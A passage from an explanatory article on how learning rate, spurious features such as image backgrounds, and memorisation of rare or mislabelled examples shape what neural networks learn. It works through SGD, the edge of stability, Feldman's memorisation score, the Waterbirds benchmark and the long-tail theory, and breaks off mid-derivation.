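# Learning rate, spurious features and benign memorisation in neural networks

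## What learning rates, spurious features and memorised examples are

A neural network's learning rate sets how far the network's weights move at each step of training. Engineers usually choose it for practical reasons, because training is slow if the rate is too small and fails if it is too large. The learning rate also affects what the finished network has learned. A network can fit its training data by using patterns that still hold on new data, by using patterns that hold only in the training set, or by storing individual examples. Two training runs can reach the same score on the training set with different mixtures of these, and changing the learning rate is one way to change the mixture.

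Some researchers favour large learning rates on the grounds that they make a network less likely to store rare examples. Others have found that storing rare examples can make a network more accurate. Both could be true, and the explanation starts with what a single training step does.

### One step of training

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on labelled examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise it fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, write the usual rule like this:

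$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in \Omega_t} \ell\big(y_i, f_{w_t}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $f_{w_t}(x_i)$ for the network's output on input $x_i$, $y_i$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\Omega_t$ is a mini-batch of $b$ examples drawn at random from the training set. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, which takes a lot of computation, so nearly everyone uses mini-batches instead. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

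The mini-batch gradient matches the full gradient only on average, because each batch overweights the examples it contains and omits the rest. This makes the weights jitter during training. The learning rate multiplies the whole gradient, including this noise, so training is noisier at large learning rates (and at small batch sizes). With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, each example appears once every 500 steps, and the 499 steps in between can partly overwrite what the network stored about it.

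Most training runs start with a large $\eta$ and lower it, in stages or smoothly, which is called annealing. As $\eta$ falls, the jitter shrinks and the weights settle. So "a large learning rate" can mean large throughout or large only at the start, and results from one case may not apply to the other.

The loss function also affects how much each example contributes to the gradient. A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the derivative has size 0.01. If it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6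 and the derivative has size 0.99, about a hundred times as large. Early in training, the common patterns dominate the gradient because so many examples share them. Late in training, most of the gradient comes from the few examples that the network still gets wrong. With squared error, by contrast, gradients persist even on examples that the network already classifies confidently, as Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*.

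### Curvature and the edge of stability

Consider a loss with a single weight, $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} a w^2$, a valley with its floor at zero and curvature $a$. The gradient is $aw$, so one step gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta a)\, w_t .$$

Each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$, so this multiplier determines whether the weight converges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a curvature of 20 as its illustration. With $\eta = 0.09$ the multiplier is −0.8, and a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, approaching the minimum at 0. With $\eta = 0.11$ the multiplier is −1.2, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The weight moves to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and reaches 6.2 after ten steps. The boundary between the two cases is a multiplier of −1, which occurs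 when the curvature equals $2/\eta$.

The example also has a second direction, with a curvature of only 1. The multiplier there is 0.89 at $\eta = 0.11$, so the weight converges in that direction. Training still diverges if any one direction is too steep.

A real network has as many directions as it has weights. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, which Cohen and colleagues call the sharpness. They ran full-batch gradient descent on a range of networks and found that sharpness rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over the long run, even though the reasoning above predicts that training should diverge once sharpness passes $2/\eta$. This regime is called the edge of stability. In one of their runs, with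 $\eta = 0.01$, sharpness climbed to 200, the weights began to swing along the steepest direction, the loss spiked about 215 steps later, and then training recovered.

The learning rate therefore caps sharpness, and annealing raises the cap. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, sharpness started to rise at once and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. They also simulated training with infinitesimally small steps, which removes the cap, and sharpness in a standard image network on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes) rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

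Sharpness behaves somewhat differently in most practical training. Under cross-entropy, it usually drops near the end, because the loss flattens out as the network becomes confident. With mini-batches, the sharpness of the full loss stays below $2/\eta$. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2025 that the curvature of the mini-batch's loss along the mini-batch's own gradient settles at $2/\eta$ instead.

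A large learning rate may make it harder for a network to memorise examples. Giving one odd example a different label from its neighbours takes a sharp bend in the network's function. Sharp bends tend to mean high curvature, which a large learning rate caps. This mechanism is a reasonable guess, but nothing so far proves it.

### Core and spurious features

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a network can do well by using either the bird or the background. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help to classify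 the bird.

The look of the bird is a core feature: it predicts the label in training and at test time. The background is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in training only. Barsbey and colleagues put this formally by splitting the input $x$ into a part $x^c$ and a part $x^s$ such that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

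Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the test distribution. If the Waterbirds test set had the same 95% split as the training set, a network that used only the scenery would score about 95%, and the test wouldn't reveal the problem. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that this can happen when the training and test data come from one original collection. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that statisticians instead call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, whether or not it carries over to new data.

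Whether a spurious feature does damage also depends on the task. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tinted handwritten digits so that each digit almost always appeared in its own colour, then tested on images where colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one trained on data without the link. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although digit and colour were just as closely linked in its training data. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does damage only when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

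Papers on spurious features often call a training example bias-aligned if the spurious feature suggests the correct label, as with a duck on a lake, and bias-conflicting if it suggests the wrong one, as with a duck in a forest. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which about 240 are bias-conflicting, including 56 of waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy barely reflects performance on groups that small. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately for each combination of label and background and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. Their standard network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% (with the groups weighted as in training), but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions in the training set in a way that didn't carry over to new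 ones.

### The memorisation score

One way to fit an exception is to store it. The network picks up an example-specific feature, some detail of that one image that no other training image shares, and ties the label to it. Nobody can read this off the weights directly, so Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by its effect:

$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(S)}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big] \; - \; \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

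$\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without example $i$, and $h$ is a trained network. Suppose we train 100 networks with a photograph in the training set, and 98 of them give it its label. We then train 100 more without the photograph, and 23 of them give it that label. The score is 0.98 − 0.23 = 0.75. For a typical photograph the counts might be 99 and 97, a score of 0.02, because networks can learn to label it from the other images. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

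Applying the formula directly would require retraining many times for every example, or millions of runs on an ordinary dataset. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated the scores from 2,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more.

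The score is a property of the training procedure, which includes the learning rate, and not of any single network. We can therefore test the claim that a large learning rate reduces memorisation by measuring whether scores fall as $\eta$ rises. A score can fall because the networks fit the example less often when trained on it, or because they generalise better and get it right more often without having seen it. For example, the photograph's score would drop from 0.75 to 0.25 if only 48 of the first hundred networks still fitted it, or if 73 of the second hundred got it right.

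Feldman also shows that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.25. Memorisation still differs from overfitting in the everyday sense, where further training makes test results worse. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) insist on this distinction in *SoK*, a survey of the field, because memorising particular examples can raise test accuracy.

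### Rare examples that look alike in training

A training set like Waterbirds might contain three awkward photographs. The first shows a correctly labelled puffin from directly below, and is the only picture from that angle. The second shows an ordinary woodpecker mislabelled as a waterbird. The third shows an ordinary duck on a forest floor.

The puffin is an atypical example. Storing its label may help if another puffin seen from below appears at test time. The woodpecker is mislabelled. The training set has plenty of correctly labelled woodpeckers, so storing this label doesn't help and may cause errors on similar birds. The duck is bias-conflicting. Unlike with the other two, the network has a good alternative to storing its label, which is to learn what ducks look like and stop relying on the scenery.

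Early in training, bias-conflicting, mislabelled and rare examples can all have a high loss and a gradient that opposes what the rest of the data teaches. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on bias-aligned examples was near zero. They compare this with earlier work in which networks learned randomly labelled examples late in training. Feldman and Zhang found atypical images mixed with outliers and mislabelled ones among the ImageNet images with high memorisation scores. Usynin and colleagues go further and call low-quality or mislabelled examples statistically indistinguishable, during training, from useful examples of a rare type.

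Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the examples themselves. In a set of 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks, Kwag and colleagues made 50 atypical images by pushing their pixel values far from the other class's average, and 50 mislabelled ones by flipping the labels of very typical images. They could then follow each group through training, which usually isn't possible with an ordinary dataset.

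### Harmless and beneficial memorisation

People call memorisation "benign" when it is harmless, meaning it leaves test accuracy unchanged, or when it is beneficial, meaning it improves test accuracy. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists "benign memorization" as a technical term with a third sense, in which a network learns useful features from randomly labelled data with the help of data augmentation.

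"Benign overfitting" refers to memorisation in the harmless sense, where a model fits every training label exactly, noise included, but still predicts well, contrary to what classical statistics would lead one to expect. Fitting every label exactly is called interpolation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts how Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can fit completely random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks do well on new images when the labels are real. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this is possible in the simplest setting. It studies the rule with the smallest weights among all the linear rules that fit $n$ noisy examples exactly. If the data vary slightly in a great many directions that hardly matter for prediction, this rule absorbs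 the label noise as tiny adjustments spread over all of them, which barely affect its predictions on new examples. With $p$ such directions of equal size, the noise adds to the test error roughly in proportion to $n/p$, so $p$ has to be much larger than $n$. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies that something has gone wrong.

Overfitting in ordinary networks is not quite benign. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained image networks to interpolate data with some labels flipped, and found that the noise raised test error by a moderate amount that persisted as the training set grew. They call this tempered overfitting. Overfitting was benign in networks that stopped training early. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) adds that almost all the work on benign overfitting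 in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples. Even where the theory applies, it gives no reason to prefer interpolation, since Feldman and Zhang observe that standard methods that don't interpolate do just as well under the same conditions.

### Two claims that pull against each other

The first claim is that large learning rates reduce both memorisation and reliance on spurious features. Barsbey and colleagues argue for the effect on spurious features, based on training runs on many datasets at many learning rates. The second claim is that memorising rare examples can improve accuracy. It comes mainly from Feldman's long-tail theory, which holds that rare types of example make up so much of real data that a network is less accurate if it doesn't memorise them.

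The same learning rate applies to the whole training set. If a large one discourages the network from memorising examples just because they are rare and hard to fit, the network becomes less likely to memorise the puffin as well as the mislabelled woodpecker. It would then resist noise but make more mistakes on unusual birds. The claims are compatible if large learning rates are more selective than that, or if the gain on common cases outweighs the loss on rare ones.

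The first claim could also fail if suppressing memorisation makes a network rely more on spurious features. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports on a training penalty that suppresses memorisation directly, without changing the learning rate. The penalty improved test accuracy only when a large fraction of the dataset was available. The proposed explanation is that when there are too few examples, a network that can't memorise them individually has to rely on the features they share, some of which are spurious.

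## How memorising exceptions lets a network keep a spurious feature

Only bias-conflicting examples train a network not to rely on a spurious feature. A network that classifies Waterbirds images by their backgrounds gets ducks on forest floors wrong, and those errors push its weights towards using the bird's appearance. If the network can memorise these exceptions one by one, it stops making the errors that would push it away from the background. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using a model simple enough to work through by hand. They conclude that a spurious feature need not ruin a network's predictions by itself, but does damage when combined with memorisation.

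### A model with three kinds of feature

Each example has a label $y$ and a background $a$, both either +1 or −1. The input is a list of $d+2$ numbers:

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \epsilon)$$

The core feature $x_y$ is a number close to $y$, and the spurious feature $x_a$ is a number close to $a$. In training, $a$ equals $y$ in 90% of examples, but at test time it does so in only half. The factor $\gamma = 5$ makes the spurious feature larger and so easier to learn. The last $d$ numbers, $\epsilon$, are the example-specific features, which are random noise that differs from example to example and is unrelated to $y$ or $a$. Bayat and colleagues compare this setup to photographs of cows and camels, where the animal is $x_y$, the grass or sand is $x_a$, and all the irrelevant pixels are $\epsilon$.

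The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs the score's sign. It trains on the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose that $x_y$ is exactly $y$, $x_a$ is exactly $a$, and all weights start at zero. The classifier then gives every label a probability of 0.5, so every example's derivative has size 0.5. The gradient has size 0.5 on the core weight and 0.5 × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2 on the spurious weight, where the exceptions cancel part of the gradient from the other examples. The spurious weight also multiplies an input five times as large as the core weight does. After one step, the spurious feature therefore contributes $10\eta$ to the score, 20 times the core feature's $0.5\eta$.

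Without noise, as the spurious weight grows, the network classifies the bias-aligned examples correctly and their derivatives shrink, while it misclassifies the exceptions and their derivatives approach 1. If the core weight had not moved, the two groups would balance at a spurious contribution of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on bias-aligned examples and 0.1 on exceptions. The spurious weight stops growing at that point, but both groups still push the core weight upwards, with an average derivative of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Only the core feature can correct the exceptions, so its weight keeps growing until it outweighs the spurious one. In Bayat and colleagues' simulation, the classifier ended up with perfect accuracy on new exceptions.

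Suppose each example now also contains noise, and 100 of the 1,000 training examples are exceptions. The noise vectors are all perpendicular to each other and have a squared length of 4,000. Each step moves the weights slightly along every example's noise vector, which raises that example's score and no other's. For an exception with a derivative of 0.9, this adds 0.9 × 4,000$\eta$ / 1,000 = 3.6$\eta$ per step, against 0.18$\eta$ from the core feature. The classifier therefore fits the exceptions through their noise long before the core weight has grown much. Their derivatives then drop towards zero, and so does the pressure to use the core feature. In the simulation with noise, the training loss still went to zero, but the classifier failed on new exceptions, whose noise was not in the training data.

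### Why longer training doesn't fix it

Longer training does not make the core weight overtake the spurious weight, even though the core weight never quite stops growing. This is because gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges to the max-margin direction when a linear classifier can fit every training label. The max-margin direction is the direction of the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

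Two ways of reaching a score of 1 can then be compared by their sum of squared weights, where smaller is better. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, which gives a sum of 1. Using the spurious feature takes a weight of 0.2, which contributes only 0.04, but it leaves each exception at −1, so the exception's noise has to supply +2. With noise vectors of squared length 4,000, as in the example above, this adds $2^2/4{,}000 = 0.001$ per exception, or 0.1 for all 100. The total is 0.14, much less than with the core feature alone. The smallest sum of all comes from a mixture in which the spurious feature contributes about six times as much as the core feature. If the noise vectors had a squared length of only 40, storing the exceptions would add 10, and using only the core feature would give a smaller sum than using the spurious feature and storing the exceptions.

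Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first worked out this argument in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input numbers each and a spurious feature scaled up by a factor of 10. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples but still fitted all of them. It scored below 40% on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, whereas a classifier using only the core feature would have scored 100%.

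Bayat and colleagues' Theorem 2.2 covers both cases. It concerns a linear classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on large weights. The number of examples $n$ goes to infinity, the penalty goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the spurious feature agrees with the label more than 50.1% of the time in training. The classifier then fits all its training examples, and what it does with a new example depends on the noise:

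- If the noise shrinks to nothing, the classifier relies on the core feature and gives the correct label.
- The classifier answers with the background, whatever the label, if the noise stays above some fixed size and two further conditions hold. The number of noise features must be much larger than $\log n$, so that different examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. And $\gamma$ must be much larger than $\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the size of the noise in each feature and $m$ is the number of bias-aligned examples.

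The second result looks too general as printed. The last step of its proof uses a theorem by Puli and colleagues that has stricter conditions: exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, and the number of noise features is at least proportional to the number of exceptions times $\log n$. Comparing weight sizes suggests why something like the second condition is necessary, since a model with far fewer noise features than exceptions can't memorise the exceptions with small weights. The mechanism is sound, but it needs a model with plenty of spare capacity.

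### Larger models and the price of memorising

A neural network's spare capacity comes largely from its size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested what happens when a model is overparameterised, meaning larger than it needs to be to fit every training label. They weighted the loss so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to say whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature was gender. The narrowest network, which couldn't fit all the training images, had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit them all scored below 40% on the same measure, although their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% and the best large one 57.6%. Without the extra weight on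 small groups, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation differs from Bayat and colleagues' in assuming that the core feature is noisy, so a model has to memorise some examples whichever feature it uses. A model that uses the spurious feature must memorise the exceptions, while one that uses the core feature must memorise every example whose core feature is misleading, which could be a sizeable share of the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when exceptions are rare and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the max-margin solution uses the spurious feature, because this requires less memorising. In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group when 90% of examples were bias-aligned, but better when the groups were balanced.

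A mild preference for memorising fewer examples leads these models to the spurious feature, because that feature leaves only a few exceptions to memorise. Discouraging memorisation therefore helps only if storing those exceptions becomes harder than learning the core feature.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that deleting data worked better than reweighting it. They deleted bias-aligned images until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on the remaining images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Reweighting doesn't change the max-margin solution, whereas deletion removes most of the examples that made solutions using the core feature need larger weights.

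### Why the spurious feature usually comes first

In the linear model, the spurious feature comes first because of the factor of 5. In real images the advantage is usually simplicity: a patch of blue is easier to detect than a webbed foot. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for this. If $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of bias-aligned examples, the spurious feature dominates early training when

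$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c .$$

With 90% bias-aligned examples, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. The proof approximates a very wide network as a linear model. Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order in an ordinary image network on Waterbirds, where the background's effect on the output levelled off well before the bird's.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, define a feature's simplicity by how quickly a network can learn it. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries and the spurious feature was the product of four others, which is much easier to learn. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the spurious correlation was stronger. With a different family of functions, however, the network learned both features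 at the same time rather than the spurious one first, which is a problem for methods that identify exceptions by the network's early mistakes.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result of this kind for a two-layer network without replacing it with a linear approximation. The label depends on whether the first two entries of the input differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither entry alone predicts the label, so the early gradient barely favours the rule. The third entry is spurious but agrees with the label most of the time, and the network can use it directly.

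The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the spurious weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the input. In the second phase, the network is already confident about the bias-aligned examples, so their gradients shrink. Those gradients also drove the growth of the XOR weights, so learning of the core feature stalls. If the share of exceptions is well below $1/\log d$, the network's accuracy is close to 100% on bias-aligned inputs and close to zero on exceptions by the time it would have learned XOR without a spurious feature.

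Every mini-batch in this theorem consists of fresh examples, so a network can rely on a spurious feature for a long time without memorising any of them. But this reliance need not last. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger share of exceptions, the XOR weights overtook the spurious ones in some neurons. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the spurious contribution levels off at $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. With 10% exceptions this is 2.2, the same balance point as in the linear model. The core feature then grows at a steady exponential rate, which is about four times slower with 1% exceptions than with 10%. Qiu and colleagues also used fresh data, and their network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even when the correlation was 0.99.

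With a fixed training set, the network trains on the same exceptions repeatedly and may memorise them before it has learned the core feature. Once it has memorised them, most of the gradient that was slowly strengthening the core feature disappears.

### Signs of storage in Waterbirds

Bayat and colleagues looked for this in a real network by estimating each training image's self-influence. Self-influence is the memorisation score calculated from the probability the network gives the image's label, instead of from whether its answer is right. They approximated it with TRAK, which uses saved copies of a network. Under ordinary training, bias-conflicting images such as waterbirds on land had higher self-influence than bias-aligned ones. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if the bias-conflicting images were harder to learn.

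You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where a network stores the exceptions it memorises. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and switched off up to three of its channels (groups of weights that detect one pattern), choosing those with the largest gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points on the bias-conflicting groups, and by at most about 2 on the others. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if the channels stored information about particular training images. However, even before any channels were switched off, the network classified only 48% of its training images of landbirds on water correctly, so it hadn't memorised most of them.

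*FairDropout* (2025) comes closer to testing cause and effect. It reports that switching off the neurons most critical to individual bias-conflicting examples improved worst-group accuracy on test images in about 75% of cases. If those neurons had held only harmless extra detail, there would be little reason to expect an improvement.

### Training against held-out predictions

A network's predictions on its own training images can't reveal whether it has stored them. Its predictions on images it hasn't seen can. Bayat and colleagues use this in a method called memorisation-aware training, or MAT. They first train two networks on random halves of the data, in a way that encourages each to rely on spurious features, and have each predict the labels of the other half. A calibration step turns these held-out predictions into probabilities $\bar{p}^{\,ho}$. They then train the final network with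 the logarithms of those probabilities added to its logits:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{MAT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(\text{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar{p}^{\,ho}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big),\, y_i\Big)$$

Suppose the held-out prediction gives a duck in a forest a 5% chance of being a waterbird. Before the final network has learned anything, the added terms give the correct label a probability of 5%, so the derivative has size 0.95. For a duck on a lake with a held-out prediction of 95%, the derivative has size 0.05, so the forest duck counts nineteen times as much. The final network gains little by learning the lake feature because the added terms in effect already account for it.

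The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent from Bayat and colleagues. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature, and CivilComments contains comments to classify as toxic or not. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst group and requires the group label of every training example. Logit correction uses a biased network to adjust the logits of a second network. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on badly predicted examples. XRM infers the groups from mistakes on held-out examples and passes them to GroupDRO.

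| Method | Group labels available | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Ordinary training | validation only | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Logit correction | validation only | 90.5 | 88.1 | – | 70.3 |
| AFR | validation only | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| MAT | validation only | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
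| Ordinary training | none | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| MAT | none | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

MAT does better than ordinary training in every comparison, by as much as 43 points on CelebA, but it isn't clearly better than the best competing methods. Logit correction and AFR score higher on Waterbirds, and XRM scores higher on CivilComments when no group labels are available. The figures for these three methods come from their own papers, so the training conditions may differ.

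MAT also lowered self-influence and made it more even across groups, which Bayat and colleagues take as evidence that less memorisation led to better generalisation. The experiment can't establish this, because the shifted logits also directly discourage use of the background. Memorisation could instead have fallen because the network learned to recognise ducks, which leaves fewer exceptions to store.

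Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds with validation labels. Some drop may be unavoidable. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions as long as the test data have the same correlations as the training data.

Fazla and Hashemi use a similar pair of networks to choose training data. Their first network learns the spurious feature, and the second learns what remains after a logit correction. They measure how difficult an example is for each network by its average loss over training, which takes little compute and stands in for its memorisation score. They keep the examples that are difficult for the first network, add others until they have 10% of the original data, and run ordinary training on that subset. So the method keeps the examples a network would be likely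 to memorise and deletes most of the others. In Waterbirds, 10% is about 480 images, enough for all 240 or so exceptions and an equal number of bias-aligned images if the sorting works perfectly.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds, and from 56.6% to 83.4% on a set of coloured digits where 99.5% of examples were bias-aligned. Much of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from balancing the groups, since a random selection balanced using group labels did slightly better, at 92.7%. On the digits, the same method of random selection reached only 71.7%, though its results varied widely between runs.

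### Good, bad and ugly memorisation

Memorisation is not always harmful, and Bayat and colleagues use a regression example to show how its effects vary. The model must predict a number that depends on a core feature, but the training labels contain random errors. Each input also includes noise specific to that example, at one of three levels. At each level, they train the model until it fits the faulty labels almost exactly.

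- With weak noise features (a standard deviation of 0.0001), the model learns the true curve and uses the noise to absorb the label errors. Its predictions have a sharp spike at each training point and follow the curve everywhere else. Bayat and colleagues call this good memorisation.
- With noise features ten times as strong, fitting through the noise is easy enough that the model learns the true curve only partly. This is bad memorisation, the same failure as in the spurious-feature model.
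- With no noise features at all, the model can only fit the errors by bending its curve through every point, and it predicts badly in between. This is ugly memorisation, and stopping training early generally prevents it.

Memorisation in the "good" case is only harmless, although the paper describes it as benefiting generalisation. The memorised errors don't improve any prediction on new data.

Having no noise features gives the worst result in the regression example but the best in the classification model because the labels differ. In the classification model, every label is correct and the core feature explains all of them, so a model that can't store exceptions has to learn the core feature. In the regression example, no feature explains the errors in the labels, so a model that can't store them separately has to distort the rule it applies to everything else. In the earlier photographs,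 storing the duck on the forest floor does harm, but storing the mislabelled woodpecker may help.

### What the linear model leaves out

The learning rate doesn't appear in Theorem 2.2, which describes the weights that minimise a loss but not the steps that lead to them. Bayat and colleagues do say that $\gamma$ changes a feature's "learning rate", but they mean how fast the model picks up the feature, which depends on the data. In their experiments they searched over learning rates and kept the setting with the best validation accuracy, but they didn't report how the rate itself affected the results.

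In a linear model, the learning rate may not matter much. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that if a linear classifier can fit all its training labels, full-batch gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction at any constant learning rate, even one large enough to make the loss oscillate. Convergence is very slow, however, with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so a run of realistic length could stop at a point that does depend on the rate. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, too, the learning rate affects only the speed of training. Within the permitted range, halving it doubles the number of steps and leaves the order of events the same.

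Wu and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits. Unlike the linear model, it had better test accuracy with a learning rate of 0.1 than with 0.01. If a large learning rate weakens reliance on spurious features by making exceptions harder to store, it must do so through effects missing from the linear model, such as the cap on sharpness or mini-batch noise.

The model also has no atypical examples. Each of its exceptions has a good core feature, so memorising one is always a substitute for learning that better feature. This may not be true of an atypical example, such as the puffin seen from below. The long-tail theory is about such examples.

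## How memorising rare examples can improve test accuracy

If a training set has only one photo of a puffin seen from below, and the other examples don't help a network to label it, the network has to memorise that photo to label similar test images correctly. Feldman's long-tail theory gives a lower bound on the test accuracy that a network loses by not memorising such examples.

### The cost of not fitting a rare example

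Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, such as puffins seen from below, ducks on lakes and woodpeckers on tree trunks. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. Nobody knows in advance how common each subpopulation is, so Feldman draws each frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies, then rescales them to add up to 1. For photographs and text, a realistic list has a few high frequencies and a long tail of low ones.

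Some subpopulations contribute exactly one example to the training set. Feldman's Theorem 2.3 implies that, for any training procedure $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\text{err}(\mathcal{A}) \;\geq\; \text{opt} \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{errn}(\mathcal{A}, 1)\big].$$

Here $\text{err}(\mathcal{A})$ is the expected test error, and opt is the lowest expected test error that any procedure could achieve. The term $\text{errn}(\mathcal{A},1)$ counts the one-off training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Each of them adds at least $\tau_1$ to the test error, where

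$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

The number of training examples is $n$, the frequency of a subpopulation is $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}_\alpha$ is an average over the possible frequencies.

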